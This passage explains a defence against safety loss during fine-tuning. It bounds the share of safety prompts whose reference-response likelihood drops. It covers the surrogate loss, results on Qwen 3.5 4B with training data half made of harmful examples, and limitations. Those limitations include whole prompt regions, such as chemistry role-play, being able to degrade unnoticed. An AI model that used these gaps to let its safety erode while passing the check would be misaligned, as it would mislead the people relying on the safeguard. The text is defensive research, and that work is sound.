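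Their alternative limits the share of prompts that get much worse. Each safety prompt x has a good reference response y. The loss of safety on that prompt is

Δ = log P(old model writes y) − log P(new model writes y),

and the constraint is that Δ may exceed τ on at most a share α of the prompts. In the experiments, τ was 0.1 and α was 5%.

Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, and a count of prompts above a threshold does not. The researchers therefore replace the count with the average of

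max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0),

which is always at least as large as the share being limited. At each training step, the program checks whether the ordinary update would push this average towards or past its limit too quickly. If so, it makes the smallest change to the update that prevents this. The extra calculation roughly doubles the time per step.

The researchers set β = 10, which simplifies the expression to max(10Δ, 0). The constraint they tested therefore sets a strict limit of 0.005 on the average loss and doesn't let improvements on some prompts cancel losses on others. The results support using this stricter average as much as they support counting regressions.

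The experiments used three models that the researchers had first trained on safe responses. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary tasks, with harmful examples making up half of the data. The harmful rate is the share of 700 held-out prompts that drew a response flagged by a moderation model. These are the results for Qwen 3.5 4B:

| Method | Sentiment task: harmful rate | Accuracy | Maths task: harmful rate | Accuracy |
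|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad, an earlier defence | 44.5% | 96.7% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| AsFT, an earlier defence | 37.1% | 95.2% | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab's constraint | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The constraint prevented the rise in harmful responses on the sentiment task with little loss of accuracy. On maths, it prevented nearly all of the rise but also most of the learning.

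The constraint preserves the starting model's level of safety, even if that level is low. The initial safety training had raised Llama 3.1 8B's harmful rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, and fine-tuning it on the sentiment task with the constraint left the rate at 77.6%. The constraint also applies to the probability of fixed reference responses, so the model's own responses could become less safe without violating the constraint. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own responses in future work.

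A limit on the share of prompts that get worse also doesn't control which regions they fall in. Chemistry role-play makes up exactly 5% of the prompts in the invented example, so with α at 5%, every prompt in that region could get much worse without breaking the limit. A separate limit for each region would prevent this, but each region would need enough safety examples of its own.
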